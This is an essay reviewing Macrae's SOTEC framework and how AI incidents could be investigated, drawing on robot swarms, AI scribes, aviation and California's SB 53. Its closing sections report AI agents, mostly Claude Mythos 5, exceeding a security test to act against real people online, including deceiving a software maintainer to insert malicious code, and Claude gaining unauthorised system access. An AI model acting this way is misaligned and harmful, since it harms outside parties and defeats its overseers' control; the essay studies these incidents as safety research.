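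Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, worked through an imaginary case in more detail. Engineers in Bristol were developing a real swarm of 20 small robots that might one day store and fetch coats at public events, but the cloakroom in the study was imaginary. Macrae had given no procedure for applying SOTEC, so the team devised one. A researcher explained the five domains to two swarm engineers and a computer scientist, using the Uber crash as an example. He then wrote scenarios around the patterns, asked the three whether the scenarios were plausible, and adjusted them.

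In one scenario, a robot with a faulty camera behaves as if it were carrying a container when it is not, takes precedence over other robots and clutters the floor. In response, the team wrote a regulatory requirement that the swarm must be able to identify a faulty robot and stop it from disrupting the others.

The group recognised 22 of the 24 patterns. This is limited support for SOTEC because the engineers had learned the categories first, and it is easy to imagine almost any organisation rushing a launch or discouraging complaints. All three were also co-authors of the paper, and Downer's earlier work had helped to shape the epistemic domain. Winter and colleagues warn that the results depend on the experts' assumptions, and note that all the engineers were able-bodied, which matters when robots are to move among the public. They argue that conventional assessments might easily have missed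 some of these risks. The team had already analysed the same cloakroom with a more technical method, but the paper does not compare the two lists of risks.

The two patterns the group changed are more informative than the 22 it accepted. Macrae used "simulatory inattention" to mean that developers neglect simulation, as Uber reportedly did. The swarm engineers faced nearly the opposite danger: they might trust simulation too much. A robot that moves 30 centimetres out of the way in the software might move only 10 in a real room. The group renamed simulatory inattention "insufficient testing". It also renamed competitive secrecy "technical novelty", although the definition still concerned reluctance to share safety data.

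The scenarios also have a discrepancy, since the paper counts 24 but its tables contain only 23. Sensitivity smoothing is missing from the tables, and a scenario about smoothing the robots' motion appears under capability constraints instead. The exercise is therefore better evidence that the five domains work as a checklist for discussion than that there are 24 distinct kinds of failure.

### AI scribes and errors that build up

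An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Medical Economics (2026) reports a survey of 598 British general practitioners in which 40 per cent were using scribes and another 23 per cent had used them before. Those who used them did so in an average of 60 per cent of their consultations. In 2026 Macrae used scribes as an example of how AI could cause harm gradually rather than in one dramatic accident.

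He begins with the language models that write the notes. These models can leave out something the patient said, invent a condition or get a dose wrong, and the same conversation can produce a different note each time. Clinicians therefore have to check every draft. But people get worse at repetitive checking as they go on, tend to trust automated output, and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. False sentences are also hard to notice because they read as fluently as true ones.

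Pressure to deploy makes this worse. NHS England expects healthcare providers to adopt scribes quickly, and the government's ten-year health plan suggests that using them in every emergency department could make room for more than 9,000 extra patients a day. If managers have already committed the saved time to seeing more patients, clinicians will have less time for checking. Any error they miss stays in the record, where the next clinician may take it as fact. Macrae worries that, in the long term, people will stop trusting the records as a whole.

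Much like Uber's vehicle operator, the clinician is the last defence against a machine that usually works. The clinician's task is harder in one way, because the operator had to notice a person in the road, whereas the clinician has to remember a conversation well enough to see that a plausible sentence is untrue. Omissions may be even harder to catch, because there is no false sentence to notice. Lucas Seuren, quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences*, warns that patients' stories may be lost, which could further disadvantage people who are already marginalised.

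Even an alert checker may have reasons to defer to an AI tool. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, give an example from imaging rather than notes. A specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. To overrule the tool, the specialist must document and justify the decision not to do a biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right.

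Macrae's account of scribes is plausible, but it does not show how large the problem is. The number of false entries depends on how many notes scribes draft, how often those drafts contain errors and how many of the errors clinicians miss. The survey of general practitioners helps estimate only the first. Macrae does not estimate the other two or compare scribes' errors with those of clinicians who write their own notes.

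Still, scribes could provide a better test of SOTEC than another fatal crash, because researchers can check thousands of notes. They could first rate a group of clinics for time pressure, support for checking and quality of governance, then compare a sample of each clinic's notes with recordings of the consultations. If the clinics with more of the patterns Macrae describes also had more uncorrected errors, that would be evidence that the framework can predict failures, which no study has yet shown.

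## What Macrae proposes for AI incidents, and how far the aviation model carries over

Macrae's proposals for AI rest on the idea that an industry can become safer by investigating what goes wrong, as aviation did. They do not depend on whether SOTEC can predict failures. Macrae (2021) argues for this idea in a short draft essay, *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, which contrasts two kinds of investigator. "Blade runners" are the agents in Ridley Scott's film who hunt down and destroy rogue humanoid machines. "Tin kickers" are air crash investigators, named for kicking through wreckage.

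Under what Macrae calls Blade Runner governance, the authorities look for one deviant part and remove it. They judge past behaviour against a fixed standard, punish it and work in secret. Tin kickers, or air accident investigators, study the whole system, from the technology up to the regulator, and look for lessons rather than culprits. They try to understand why people's actions made sense at the time, even if those actions broke a rule. They involve everyone concerned but decide the findings themselves.

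Macrae thinks Blade Runner governance is already common in AI. He points to human operators who take the blame when a complex system fails, and to ethics guidelines that reduce accountability to deciding who was responsible. He also admits that companies have not always listened to accident investigators. Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations that federal investigators made after the fatal crash of 2016. Uber promised a safety management system for its test cars within five years, but its manufacturing partner apparently expected self-driving cars to be in large-scale use by then.

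The contrast is slightly overstated, because aviation also enforces rules and removes faulty parts. Regulators suspend pilots' licences, and in 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. The argument against punishment is that people stop reporting mistakes if they expect to suffer for it. Withdrawing a faulty AI model doesn't discourage the staff who use it from reporting, and it protects the public during the investigation. Investigators can still study the failure if somebody keeps a copy of the model and its records.

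### Seven parts of a learning infrastructure

In his paper on the Uber crash, Macrae sets out seven components of a learning infrastructure, meaning the records, roles, rules and institutions an industry uses to learn from failures.

| Component | What Macrae asks for | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| System transparency | People can see what the AI is doing and how the organisation around it makes decisions | Uber's operator had no sign that the software was holding back the brakes |
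| Event recording | "Black box" recorders, routine monitoring of small deviations, and reports from staff and the public | Learning lag: surprises arrive faster than staff can analyse them |
| Data access | Common standards for sharing safety data, and a guarantee that nobody will use it to punish | Competitive secrecy and the quashing of concerns |
| Risk professionals | Impartial safety staff from several disciplines, with authority to pause work | Uber's head of operations doubled as its safety manager |
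| Systemic investigation | Expert inquiries, within companies and across the industry, separate from blame | Secrecy and commercial pressure can distort a company's account of its own failure |
| Safety governance | A safety management system and a precise definition of the outcomes to avoid | Uber had no such system, and Arizona barely oversaw its tests |
| Learning cultures | Staff can raise problems without unfair punishment and act on urgent ones | Uber's staff had no protected channel for concerns and could not halt testing |

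The components depend on one another. A recorder is of little use if the company can withhold the data, and investigators who have the data still need staff who will explain it.

Macrae wants AI safety teams to be able to stop operations, although the airline investigators he watched had no power to give orders. The Uber crash is a good reason to give safety teams this power, but his airline fieldwork cannot show how well such a team would work. Test drivers might be less candid with people who could shut down the project that employs them.

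### Growing no faster than the capacity to learn

Macrae's most distinctive rule is that "operational activity should be scaled to epistemic capacity", meaning that a company should not run more cars, or treat more patients with AI, than it can learn from.

Suppose, for example, that a company has 100 test cars, each producing two surprising events a day, and its analysts can review 150 events a day. The backlog grows by 50 events a day and reaches 1,500 after 30 days, when a new event waits ten days for review. With 200 cars, the backlog would reach 7,500 in the same period and the wait would be 50 days. Meanwhile, the cars would be driving with faults that nobody had looked at. To keep up, the company must either run no more than 75 cars or hire more analysts.

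The rule is simple to calculate but hard to enforce, because the company decides what counts as a surprising event and could clear its backlog by raising the threshold. A review is also only the first step in learning, since someone then has to fix the fault. Macrae calls for better ways to assess an organisation's capacity to learn but does not supply a measure.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar difficulty in 2026 when it searched for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Through an automated scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model did, it found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside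 evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious.

One person reading a transcript a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to read the flagged transcripts alone. AI can greatly increase how much a company reviews, which loosens the limit that Macrae's rule would impose. But the company also has to find out what the AI misses. In this case, the fourth incident went undiscovered for seven months.

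### Four questions for hospitals

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, Macrae asks what would happen if AI played a part in a patient's death. *Systemic AI Safety*, the worksheet that accompanies it, divides the problem into four questions:

1. How will anyone know that AI has contributed to harm, or is putting patients at risk?
2. What data will people need to understand the risk, who will have it, and how will they share it?
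3. How will investigators explain what happened, and what expertise will they need?
4. Who is responsible for AI safety, and who will coordinate improvements across the health system?

In answer to the first question, Macrae wants hospitals to monitor AI continuously, much as airlines monitor flight data, and to treat a tool's introduction as the start of safety checks rather than the end. This is the main change from his earlier work on incident reporting. He proposes it because staff already under-report safety problems that involve technology, and an AI tool's part in an error may be especially hard to see. Possible warning signs include clinicians becoming less vigilant and gaps in how a hospital has validated a tool.

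The second question is difficult because no single organisation has all the evidence. The hospital has its audit logs and patients' outcomes, the manufacturer knows which version of the model was running and how it was trained, and the regulator has the validation studies. After a death, each may be afraid to share its evidence.

Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, reply that hospitals may need new duties to log and keep evidence and to give investigators access to it, "but not a separate response to harm". They would start from the patient's journey, as existing methods do, and reconstruct how clinicians and AI worked together. They also point out that investigators do not need to follow every computation inside a model, any more than they need complete access to a doctor's thoughts. The disagreement is fairly narrow, because Macrae would also build on existing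 reporting and investigation schemes, but he wants dedicated roles for AI risk that cut across the separate regulation of products, hospitals and professionals.

### What healthcare lost when it copied aviation

Healthcare has tried to copy aviation before, and Macrae was one of the critics of the result. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) recalls that reformers hoped for an "orange wire" system. In such a system, if an engineer finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft, airlines everywhere check the same wire in theirs. Healthcare instead built a system that reminded him of the 47 four-drawer filing cabinets where British Airways stored its old investigations in 1989.

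Macrae thinks hospitals copied aviation's reporting forms without its investigators. England's national system had collected 1.7 million reports, about a fifth of them concerning falls, which hospitals could have counted in other ways. Managers celebrated rising numbers of reports, although repeated reports of the same problem suggest nobody has fixed it. Many staff had to report to their own bosses, who could filter out bad news or use it against them. Reformers asked for more detail in each report, but Macrae thinks a short one is enough. If a patient has received somebody else's medicine, that alone justifies an investigation, and the investigators can find out the rest.

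He also warns against using the number of reports to measure safety, because a fall may only mean that people have got used to a problem or tired of reporting it. The warning is sound, and it weakens the argument he and his co-authors made in 2002, which relied on a fall in high-risk reports at British Airways.

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which Macrae helped to create, gave England a national investigator. Its successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, can examine everybody involved in a failure, from the technology's developer to the regulator. The government's ten-year health plan of July 2025 proposed moving this body into the Care Quality Commission, which can take action against hospitals. In 2026 Macrae still described the body as independent, but warned that policy decisions could weaken or remove the health service's existing capacity to investigate.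 If the investigators join the Commission, staff will be harder to persuade that what they say will be used only for learning.

### Where AI differs from aviation

Healthcare's experience suggests that aviation's institutions are harder to copy than its forms. AI also differs from aviation in ways that could make even good institutions less effective.

AI companies have strong reasons to keep their failures secret. Airlines compete too, but many fly the same types of aircraft, so a warning about a faulty part helps all of them and reveals little about any one airline's business. An AI company that fully explains a failure may have to reveal how it trained its model. Macrae notes that developers of self-driving cars were reportedly reluctant to share detailed data. Even if his guarantee against punishment eased their fear of blame, companies would still worry about giving useful information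 to competitors, so some sharing would probably have to be compulsory.

A single fault can also affect every copy of a model at once. Aviation has such faults too, as the orange wire shows, and a software company can often correct its product faster than airlines can rewire a fleet. The problem is harder when the harm depends on local practice, as it did with the pneumonia model that misjudged patients with asthma. Models also change quickly, and many would be out of date after the 20 months or so that the NTSB took to report on the Uber crash. Macrae accepts that learning from one incident and one organisation at a time would be too slow.

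Airlines use flight data to catch errors that crews miss, which works because a limit on altitude is easy to define. There is no similar limit for detecting a false sentence in a medical note. A computer can recognise one only by comparing it with something more reliable, such as a recording of the consultation. Continuous monitoring will therefore work best where people can define a correct result in advance. Elsewhere, a hospital would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how quickly clinicians approve drafts.

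Blame is a harder problem. A just culture protects employees, who usually gain nothing from a failure, but a company may have saved money by taking the risk. If it gets the same protection, it has less reason to be careful. Macrae proposes keeping learning and liability separate, as aviation does, and holding people to account for making improvements. This leaves courts free to act but does not ensure fairness. After the Uber crash, for example, only the operator faced criminal charges.

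### What the new laws collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

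An incident report under California's SB 53 must give the nature and date of the incident and state whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The bill, whose text the law firm Sidley reproduces, also lets members of the public report incidents. By Macrae's standards, such short reports are acceptable if an investigation follows, but SB 53 creates no equivalent of the NTSB to carry one out.

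The law also mainly covers accidents. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most near misses of the kind an airline would study fall outside the definition.

Other developers will learn little from the reports. The statute, in the version published by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies. The state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A yearly summary can reveal broad patterns, but it's too slow to serve as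 an orange-wire warning. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but Macrae has in mind a stronger protection that would stop the authorities from using safety data to punish.

### An investigator examines its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate itself in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten runs, nine of them involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations online. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

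Macrae's airline investigators would have taken this near miss seriously, because AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI also listed its own decisions among the causes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve by the intended route. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring. Staff had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved, which is close to what Macrae means by learning lag.

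In October AISI (2026) published a second inquiry, this time into why the model had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated versions of the original test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

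Crash investigators can put other pilots in a simulator, but they cannot send the same crew back into the same flight with no memory of the first one. With an AI model, investigators can replay the same situation many times, change one detail and count how often the behaviour recurs. Macrae had no evidence of this kind for the Uber crash. One limit of the method is that the people in a replay really are simulated, so a model that concludes this is right. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence.

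AISI and Anthropic both had a stake in what they were investigating, since AISI had designed and run the test and Anthropic had made the model. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day that AISI published its second inquiry. AISI deserves credit for publishing its first account within about a week. In August it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, whose scope was still under discussion. Such a review could examine why AISI's staff left internet access open for so long, which replaying the model cannot explain.
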